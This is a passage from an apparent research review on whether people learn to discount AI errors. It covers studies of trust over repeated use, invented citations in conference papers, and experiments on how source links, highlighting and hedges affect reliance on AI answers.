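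Biswas and colleagues also found that people's belief in the AI carried over between tasks. People whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief three to four points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was different. This supports the concern that trust earned on easy questions spreads to research questions. The betting experiment adds to the evidence because its researchers controlled which type of question had the errors.

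People's beliefs about an AI may change with little effect on how they use it. Only one of the six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended whether to classify someone as over or under 21. Information about the AI improved participants' beliefs about its accuracy, but they responded to its recommendations much as people without that information did.

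### How many answers a reader has to check

In all of these experiments, participants found out when the AI was wrong. A reader of research summaries has to find the errors first. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong and that the errors are independent of each other. The chance that n answers are all right is 0.9^n. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, this has to fall to 5% or less:

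0.9^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

If 10% of answers contain an error, a reader has to check 29 answers fully to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they notice only a quarter of the errors, they find one in 2.5% of answers and have to check 119. The number of answers they need to check rises quickly as systems improve.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to check if the reader notices every error | Answers to check if the reader notices a quarter of errors |
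|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 119 |
| 5% | 59 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,197 |

If a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, a reader who checks each answer in full and notices every error will find the first one at the tenth answer on average. A reader who notices only a quarter of the errors will find the first at the fortieth. The timing depends heavily on luck, and many readers will find an error sooner. But after checking ten answers, 35% of readers who notice every error would still have found nothing wrong, as would 78% of those who notice a quarter. Having seen no errors, these readers may well conclude that the system is reliable.

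Readers also can't infer from a single error how common errors are. One error in 29 checked answers is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 18%. Readers who miss most errors will tend to underestimate the rate. If 10% of answers contain an error, a reader who notices a quarter of the errors and simply counts them will estimate 2.5%, however many answers they read.

Checking many claims in one long report is quicker than checking separate answers, but the reader may learn less from it. A single misread source can cause several errors in one report and none in the next, so checking 29 claims from the same report provides less information than 29 independent checks.

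Selective discounting takes even more evidence, because the reader has to learn which kinds of claim are more often wrong as well as how many errors there are overall. Suppose a reader wants to compare four kinds of claim, such as dates, sample sizes, methods and conclusions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a given kind, the reader has to fully check 29 claims of that kind, or 116 across all four. At one check a day, this takes almost four months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

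## Months of use and researchers' habits with references

People who use an AI system for months have more chances to find its errors than participants in an hour-long experiment. They may learn how reliable it is, or they may stop checking after a long run of good answers. The studies of longer use and everyday habits cover programming, news, health information and academic references. None followed readers of AI research summaries for months while counting the errors they accepted, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether users learn to discount errors.

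### Trust over repeated use

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 71 computer science students trusted GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students answered the same trust questions near the start of a lecture, about an hour later, and after a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. On average, their trust rose over the study. Students often mentioned correct suggestions as a reason for trusting Copilot more, and incorrect suggestions were one of the main reasons for trusting it less. After the project, many also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check or correct its work.

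Trust in a tool can therefore rise while people become more aware of its limits. The students' increased trust may have been sensible, because about half of them had never used Copilot and may have expected too little of it. Use alone may not explain the rise, because the instructor also gave demonstrations during the lecture. Programmers also get feedback that readers of a summary usually lack, because wrong code often fails when they run it.

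Trust also rises in settings with less feedback. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with an LLM trusted it about 0.11 points more on a 7-point scale with each turn of the conversation, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. Neither result shows whether the system deserved the extra trust. Some of the increase may come from people learning what to ask for.

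*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of 115 people at universities, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users did. Participants who said they better understood how LLMs work trusted it less. The higher trust among frequent users is weak evidence that use builds trust, because people who distrust a tool tend to stop using it, which would make frequent users more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed.

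### Four weeks of help with judging news

Repeated use might also change people's own ability to recognise false claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* with 67 people from the US and the UK, who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news photos with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, they judged the same items again, then judged new ones on their own.

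| Judgements | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot's help | Same items, before and after the conversation | +21.3 points |
| Alone, at the start of a session | Week 4 with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| Alone, just after using the chatbot | Week 4 with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The chatbot clearly helped while people were using it. The 15.3-point fall in accuracy, almost all of it on fake items, is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot or were tired after the conversations.

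The researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group that judged the same news for four weeks without AI. Boredom or harder items in the later sessions could therefore have caused some of the decline. The difference between the two kinds of unassisted judgement could also easily be due to chance. Only one of the two falls was statistically significant, but they differ by just 8.5 points, which is small given the reported margins of error.

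The results count against the idea that people learn to spot falsehoods just by working with an AI that spots them. At the start of the last session, participants' unassisted accuracy was somewhere between 15.3 points lower and 1.7 points higher than four weeks earlier. In an exploratory analysis, people were better at detecting fakes on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (correlation of 0.29). But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and this result was barely significant.

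The experiment measured skill, not trust, and it gave participants no reason to distrust the chatbot. The researchers had removed the six of 55 items that their system got wrong, so participants were right to follow its advice. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer. Using keywords, the researchers found that participants expressed agreement with the chatbot more often by week 4 (28.5%) than in week 0 (about 21%). This increase may be good calibration to an AI that makes no mistakes.

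Rani and colleagues used participants' own accounts to classify 18 of the 67 as moving from scepticism to confidence in the AI, 14 as becoming dependent on it, and eight as becoming more sceptical. The categories seem to overlap, because the paper quotes the same remarks from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

### People who say they depend on AI

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, looked at whether habitual users are worse at noticing errors. Participants saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o, then rated their trust in the AI's text. Some saw an accurate version, and others saw one in which the researchers had changed critical medical details. This task is closer to checking a research summary than most of the earlier experiments were, because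 participants had the source on the screen and could find the errors by comparing the two texts.

The first experiment had 338 students, almost all of them studying business or economics, and three altered details per text. The second had 563 online workers and six altered details. The researchers randomly assigned who saw errors and who saw key passages in bold. They measured dependence on AI, rather than assigning it, using a questionnaire about people's habit of relying on AI tools, with scores from 1 to 5.

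In both experiments, participants trusted accurate versions more than altered ones, but this gap was smaller among people with higher dependency scores. The second experiment's results imply the following relationship on the 5-point trust scale:

trust gap = 0.20 − 0.46 × (dependency score − average score)

Someone with an average dependency score trusted the accurate version 0.20 points more than the altered one. For someone one point below average, the gap was 0.66 points. Someone one point above average would have trusted the altered version slightly more. For the students in the first experiment, the gap shrank by 0.40 points for each extra point of dependency.

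The bold text made no detectable difference in either experiment, even though it marked all six altered passages in the second. Participants may have had little motivation to compare the texts closely, since the online workers earned 50 cents and the students earned course credit regardless of their answers.

These results fit the idea that habitual use makes people less critical, but they don't show that it does. Nobody measured the same people before and after they formed the habit. Careless readers may be more likely both to depend on AI and to miss errors, and people who already trust AI may use it more.

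The measurements also have problems. Among the students, dependency and trust scores were so closely related (a correlation of 0.70) that the two questionnaires may have partly measured the same attitude. In the second experiment, two of the four trust questions were about AI tools in general, so participants had little reason to answer those two differently because of an error in the text. And people who give AI high ratings for everything have less room on a 5-point scale to rate an accurate text higher.

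### What users say after meeting hallucinations

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss.

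The percentages seem to cover all 187 users, including those who had never noticed a hallucination. If so, the share who kept their trust after noticing one could be anywhere from 25% to 72%, depending on how the other users answered. At least two participants apparently lost trust only when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. One of them was especially worried because they had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts.

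Unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that users have failed to learn. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and someone who already expects errors has no reason to trust a system less after finding one.

Two participants said they now used LLMs less, or only as a supporting tool. Another had gone back to ordinary Google searches. Others used ChatGPT as much as before but more cautiously. When asked whether they verified an LLM's answers, 38% said always, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said never.

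These figures probably overstate how much people check. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying uncritically on AI-generated summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Most participants in the smaller survey already knew about hallucinations, and the researchers had recruited them partly through their own university.

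The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead to "context-sensitive trust calibration" rather than general distrust. Participants did describe adjusting their trust to context, but mostly to how much was at stake. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when an answer had to be correct. A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the consequences of an error.

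Checking the claims that matter most is a sensible use of limited time, but it differs from selective discounting, because a claim is no more likely to be true when little depends on it. The survey couldn't test whether users also doubted the answers that were more likely to be wrong, because nobody measured the answers' accuracy.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers should be among the people best placed to learn from AI errors, because they work with references all the time and invented references are the easiest errors to catch. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often invented references reach print and surveyed researchers about their habits. Its team is separate from the one that audited Google's overviews.

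The researchers collected 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, and extracted about 2.2 million references. A program searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web. It flagged a reference if it found no close match, though a long title could differ by one or two words and still match. This left 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants checked by hand over about a month.

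More than half of the flagged references were real papers, and about a fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 had wrong details and 603 were untraceable. Invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

From 2020 to 2024, the yearly share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%, about 81% above the average for the previous five years. About 235 papers had an invalid reference in 2025, compared with about 130 expected at the earlier rate, so the rise is too large to be chance. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, cite a separate analysis of language-processing conferences that found invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, or about 1.8%, which is close to the 2025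 figure.

AI is a plausible cause of the rise, but Xu, Qiu and colleagues say their data can't establish that it was responsible. They had no record of which authors used AI, and databases may not yet list some recent work that authors cited correctly. Invalid references also existed before ChatGPT. The most frequent one in the collection gave the wrong title for AugMix, a paper on image recognition. It appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to the "cite" button on a website.

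The true number of invalid references could be much higher than 739. The researchers found no invalid references in a sample of 400 that the program had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 more among 2.2 million. The program also checked only whether the title exists, so the study doesn't measure how often a real paper fails to support the claim it is cited for.

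Still, researchers seem to keep most invented references out of their papers. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 LLMs to list references in 40 areas of computer science, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. If authors often copied such lists without checking, far more than 1.6% of papers would contain an untraceable reference. Some authors must be catching the fakes, but many probably don't take references from an LLM. In the team's survey, 73% of respondents said they mainly used Google Scholar's "cite" button.

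The test of LLMs also found that the share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. Researchers could use this pattern to discount references selectively, since a recent date was a good reason for extra suspicion, at least with these models. The pattern may not hold for systems that search the literature, and the study doesn't show whether researchers know about it.

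### What researchers say they check

The survey in *GHOSTCITE* produced 94 usable responses. The team recruited respondents through social media and by emailing 300 randomly chosen authors and committee members from the eight conferences. Of the 86 who answered the question about AI use, 75 said they used AI tools in their research.

| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | Meeting invented references "often" or "very often" | 31 of 75 (41.3%) |
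| AI users | Citing AI-suggested papers without reading them | 13 of 75 (17.3%) |
| All respondents | Copying formatted references without checking them | 39 of 94 (41.5%) |
| All respondents | Regarding invented references as a major problem or a critical crisis | 72 of 94 (76.6%) |
| Reviewers | Not checking references thoroughly | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
| Reviewers | Never suspecting invented references in a submission | 24 of 30 (80.0%) |

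Many researchers in this group had repeatedly come across invented references and considered them a serious problem, but a substantial minority still cited papers they hadn't read. The published results don't show whether these were the same people. Knowing whether researchers who often came across fakes were less likely than others to cite unread papers would suggest whether experience had taught them to check.

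The samples are small. With only 30 reviewers, the share of similar reviewers who don't check thoroughly could plausibly be from 59% to 88%. The share of AI users who cite unread papers could be from 10% to 27%. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Xu, Qiu and colleagues suspect this of their respondents because 86.7% claimed to verify references, although 41.5% admitted copying them unchecked. They also write that people in their user study who had AI assistance inserted more invalid citations, but this can't be measured with a survey.

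Careless citing is much older than LLMs. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited. The 17.3% figure comes from a different question, so the two aren't comparable, but a researcher who cites an AI-suggested paper unread may be following an old habit rather than placing special trust in AI.

Reviewers' lack of suspicion is surprising when so many AI users encounter invented references in their own work. Perhaps researchers distrust a chatbot's reference list but not the same list in a colleague's manuscript. Part of the reason is also that the problem is rare. If 1.61% of submissions contained an invalid reference, a reviewer who handled 20 papers would have only a 28% chance of receiving at least one of them. The rate among submissions may be higher than among published papers, but most reviewers would still find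 nothing wrong in most of the papers they checked.

### More attentive reviewers

Fang and colleagues asked reviewers more directly about their habits. They interviewed 12 people who had reviewed for leading conferences on AI or human-computer interaction, then surveyed 203 authors from two such conferences who had reviewing experience. Several interviewees said they had become more attentive to citation problems as AI-generated references became more common. One said they "weren't really concerned about this issue two years ago" but had since seen many misused citations. Another was worried because people had started using AI to generate reference files.

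The interviewees still checked only some citations. They looked most closely at those that supported a paper's main claims, such as comparisons with the best existing methods, and tended to skip background citations if the argument seemed reasonable. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which only three to five were truly important. Similarly, reviewers in the survey reported checking citations for methods more thoroughly than background citations, and few said they verified almost all citations to work they didn't know.

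Like the LLM users who checked only when an error would matter, these reviewers chose what to check based on its importance. This can let errors spread when many papers repeat the same claim. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter that reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. According to a 2017 analysis, fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

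In the survey, reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking them more thoroughly, so distrust doesn't seem to be what makes reviewers check. This may be because people who check citations find that most are sound, or because people who take citations seriously tend to both trust and check them. The reviewers who read conference guidelines most closely also reported more checking, although about half of those who consulted the guidelines said the guidelines didn't mention verifying citations.

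Practical obstacles may explain more. Lack of time was a problem for 88% of reviewers, 63% had trouble finding the relevant statement in the cited paper, and 43% mentioned unfamiliarity with the field. One interviewee thought someone who didn't know a field well couldn't verify 90% of the citations. Being more aware of AI errors doesn't remove these obstacles.

The interviews also can't show how much reviewers' behaviour has changed. Reviewers described their past attitudes from memory, and nobody had asked them the same questions two years earlier or counted the citations they checked. *GHOSTCITE* does measure the same thing each year, but it counts the errors left after authors and reviewers have checked the references. A rise in 2025 could mean that people checked less, or that they checked more but not enough to keep up with more AI-generated references.

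To separate growing awareness from changes in checking, researchers would need to ask the same people about both every year, and preferably record which sources they open. Reviewers' requests for help suggest that many would check more if it took less work. The most common request, from 72 of the 203 reviewers, was for a tool that finds the exact passage in the cited source meant to support a claim.

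## Source links beside an answer

Most AI research summaries give a link to a page but not the exact passage that supports a claim. A reader can open the link to check the claim, or treat the link as a sign of quality without opening it.

Readers can use source links to check claims or treat them as a sign of quality, and these uses should affect trust differently. Checking leads readers to trust supported claims more and unsupported ones less, while treating links as a sign of quality leads them to trust every answer with links more, including the wrong ones. Trusting answers with links more would be reasonable if they were more accurate, but in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, Google's health overviews scored about the same with citations as without them.

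Researchers have separated the two uses by recording who opens the links and by replacing good links with bad ones, a change that only people who check the links can notice. They have also put links beside both right and wrong answers to see which answers people follow.

### Broken and irrelevant links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people recruited to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. However, only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. Participants saw nine search questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime, each with the answer that Google's AI Overviews had given in January 2024. They rated each answer on a 7-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged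 these ratings (with bias reversed) to measure trust. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with a friend.

Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six ways of presenting it.

| How the answer appeared | People | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer without links (baseline) | 814 | – | – |
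| Presented as an ordinary search result | 842 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With source links | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertain statements highlighted | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | 857 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| After an explanation of how AI search works | 812 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Links raised trust, but only by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis also overstates the certainty of this result, because it treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. Li and Aral ran a second test in which they repeatedly reshuffled the assignment to groups and counted how often chance alone produced an effect as large. The p-value was 0.03 for links and 0.27 for the higher trust in ordinary search results, so the paper's claim that people trust AI search less than ordinary search depends mainly on their willingness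 to share.

To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken link in five of the nine answers, and with a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the links group saw three of these seven answers with a bad link and the other four with good links. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference that could be due to chance, and the true drop is unlikely to be more than about 0.05 points.

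Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because they changed only one link per answer. Readers didn't react to a single bad link, but they might have reacted if every source had been invented. Still, the audits usually found summaries with a mix of good and bad citations.

The researchers left the other two answers unchanged because both already contained errors. The overview on how governments fight inflation recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly raised trust.

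Participants with links seem to have looked at some of them. On each page, they spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks than the baseline group. If all the extra clicks were on links, they opened about one link for every three answers. They spent most of the extra time on the first three answers. But people whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

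Li and Aral found no significant difference between frequent users of AI and other people in how they responded to links. Frequent users should have responded less if experience taught people to discount links. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who had never worked in technology. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because researchers can't randomly assign people to years of experience.

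### Highlighting uncertain statements

Highlighting had a larger effect on trust than links did, in the opposite direction. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the colours by hand, not from a model's confidence. They used green for statements with valid references and orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. People in the highlighting group saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange.

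Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange (low confidence) than with both orange and green (high confidence). Li and Aral write that highlighting reduces trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but nobody saw an answer with only green, so the experiment didn't test high-confidence highlighting on its own. Green and orange together may have had little effect. If they had none, and about half of the answers had only orange, the 0.34-point gap would lower the group's average by 0.17 points, which would account for the whole effect.

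Lower trust may have been the right response, since the orange statements were in dispute. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they doubted the orange statements in particular (selective discounting) or the whole answer (uniform discounting). They spent about five seconds less on each page than the baseline group, so the colours don't seem to have made them read more carefully.

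### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with either no citations, one citation or five citations, depending on the participant. For some participants, the citations were pages that Google had returned for that answer, and for others they were all irrelevant pages, taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it.

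Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the increase from one to five wasn't. This fits the idea that people treat a citation as a sign of quality, because someone weighing the evidence would probably have found five sources more convincing than one.

Ding and colleagues also report that random citations increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13. The group averages imply a gain closer to 0.26. The researchers compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no gain. With about 100 people in each group, either figure is consistent with a true gain of zero.

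The 0.27-point loss is also hard to explain. People who didn't move the mouse over a citation saw the same bracketed number whether the page was relevant or random. They checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. If the loss came only from checked answers, those answers would have had to lose almost 3 points on average. Yet answers whose random citations were checked had an average rating of 7.55, only slightly below the average for answers without citations. Part of the loss may be due to chance, since this regression also treats ratings from the same person as independent.

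### Did checking lower trust, or did doubt lead to checking?

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less.

The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because participants rated each answer only once, after they had a chance to check it. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking for a rating before and after participants look at the sources, or by having a random half of participants open the sources.

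In a supplementary analysis, trust ratings didn't fall over the next three answers after participants found a random citation, although the researchers had expected them to. The number of checks didn't change over the ten questions either. Checking therefore doesn't seem to have caused a lasting loss of trust. This is discouraging for whether users learn to discount errors, because participants seem to have treated a useless source as irrelevant to the next answer.

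The researchers defined checking loosely, counting a check whenever the mouse passed over a citation, which showed the web address but not the page. Of the people with five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those with one. The difference may partly be because a mouse is more likely to cross five numbers by accident. Someone who only glanced at an address may have recognised a random page as irrelevant, but couldn't have found out whether a relevant page supported the answer.

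### Links beside right and wrong answers

Unlike these two experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones, and it reached a more favourable conclusion about links. Its 308 US participants answered eight two-choice questions about surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant that was right half the time.

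Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both, or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The researchers checked that all the linked pages were real and relevant. They measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination |
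|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Without links, participants relied more on wrong answers than right ones because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. Explanations increased reliance on both. Links without an explanation increased reliance on right answers by 6 points and reduced it on wrong ones by 10. The 6-point increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Most AI research summaries contain explanatory text, so the more relevant comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links to an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers by about 6 points and increased it on right ones by about 2.

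The best version depends on how accurate the system is. In the experiment, people got the most answers right with links alone (53%). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, they would have got 74% right with an explanation and links, and 69% with links alone. Both are well below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer. With a system that accurate, people would get more questions wrong by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

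Other experiments have produced similar results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers about a document. With an AI-written explanation, people relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting errors than with only the PDF. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations to the steps of a data analysis made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than they did with no explanation. However, those citations led to calculations rather than web pages.

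Kim and colleagues' participants also caught some errors without opening any sources. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Many people therefore missed or ignored the contradictions. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions may explain some of the gap between the two rates.

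### What happened when people clicked

Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time. People who had links but didn't open them were right 24% of the time, and people without links 20%. The quarter of answers where people opened a link accounted for slightly more than half of the benefit of links.

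Kim and colleagues didn't assign people to click links, so careful people may have been more likely both to click and to be right anyway. The benefit of opening a link was also limited. The linked pages were mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still followed Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. They may not have found the relevant sentence, or may have opened only one of the three pages. Ordinary readers are likely to have the same difficulty when sources are longer and claims are less clear-cut.

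The small improvement among people who had links but didn't open them is unexpected, because an unopened link should make a wrong answer more convincing. The web address alone may have helped some people. Others may have opened links only for the questions they found hardest, which would make the remaining answers look better.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Li and Aral measured trust with ratings, as did Ding and colleagues, while Kim and colleagues mainly measured what people did with the answer. When Kim and colleagues asked for ratings, the effect of links looked more like that in the other experiments. Among people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. With an explanation, it rose from 5.47 to 5.61. Some of these people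 had rejected Theta's answer and were right to be more confident, but most had followed it. Links can therefore make people more confident while also stopping some of them from adopting an error.

The tasks also differed in how useful the links could be. A reader can check the answer about Brazil on a single page of population figures, but needs more than one page to judge whether gun control reduces crime. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and its sources were mostly accurate, so a reader who clicked would often have found that the source contradicted the answer. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study chose their own questions, and ChatGPT probably answered most of them correctly, so even a relevant source would rarely have given them a reason to change their minds.

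Finally, Kim and colleagues showed every participant some answers with links and some without, which made missing links more noticeable. Twenty-nine people said they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". In the other two experiments, each person saw links either with every answer or with none. Someone who always uses the same tool is in the same position as those participants, and has little reason to think about what the links mean.

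The results are therefore compatible. Links help people reject errors if the sources are good, the question has a clear answer and people open them. Without these conditions, links mainly make an answer look better. In real summaries, a substantial share of citations don't support the claim, but none of these experiments tested wrong answers that cite relevant pages that don't support them. A reader who sees that a link works and is on the right subject may not check whether the page supports the answer.

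### Mismatched citations and "I'm not sure"

Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested whether a hedge in the text would make people check more. Six participants answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot whose answers were right half the time. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some cited a clearly unrelated page. Participants could click a button to view the source.

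Participants viewed the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After viewing it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with a mismatched one. Sohn and colleagues also report that hedging reduced adoption more when the citation was mismatched (from 60% to 50%) than when it matched (from 63% to 57%). With 60 answers in each condition, these reductions differ by two answers.

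The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants adopted about 66 of the 120 answers with mismatched citations. Only about 10 of these were among the 64 they had checked, so they must have adopted nearly all of the 56 they hadn't checked. By the same calculation, they adopted only 62% of the unchecked answers with matching citations, even though they couldn't tell the two kinds apart without viewing the source. With six participants, the study can suggest that hedging prompts checking, but it can't establish the size of the effect.

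Even if the figures are right, rejecting answers with mismatched citations wouldn't have helped these participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers made half of the answers correct whether or not the citation matched, so a participant who rejected every answer with a mismatched citation would have rejected as many correct answers as incorrect ones. A mismatched citation is still a good reason to look for another source.

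### How often people open the links

The benefit of checking depends on how many people do it outside experiments. Lieb's analysis of the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025 covered 12,593 Google searches with an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one, and they ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

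A lack of links can't explain the 1%, because 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the analysis covered only the first three links in each summary, and the researchers collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Many of the searches were probably also too trivial to need checking. But the figure comes from people's normal browsing, and it is far below the rates in the experiments.

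Studies of chatbots found that users checked sources more often, but still not much. In the user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%. No other system in the study had higher rates. Satisfaction was high even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

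| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Lieb) | Clicking a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Answers to people's own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Online quiz (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a link | 26% of answers |
| Participants thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a link | 64% |
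| Laboratory quiz (Sohn and colleagues) | Viewing the source | 30% to 70% of answers |

The thinking-aloud figure comes from a preliminary study of 16 people who described their thoughts to the researchers while using ChatGPT. These settings differ in many ways, but people seem to check more when they know they are being watched or when their task is to decide whether an answer is right. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much links protect ordinary users. If people in Kim and colleagues' quiz had clicked links for 1% of the answers instead of 26%, most of the benefit that came with clicking would have disappeared.

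People who look at a source don't always evaluate it. According to *Who says that's true?*, Technion university's summary of a study in the journal *PLOS ONE*, chatbot users often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. Almost none asked the chatbot for evidence or for its reasons for choosing a source. A familiar name is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that the page supports the chatbot's claim.

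Clicking source links may be rare partly because it takes the reader away from the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people engage more with sources when the evidence appears within the answer, for example behind a dropdown button.

People who open links at the rate Lieb found get very little feedback in ordinary use on whether the answers are right. Someone who sees ten AI summaries a day and opens a link in 1% of them opens about three links a month, and one link is seldom enough to check a whole answer.

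## Tools for checking a summary against its papers

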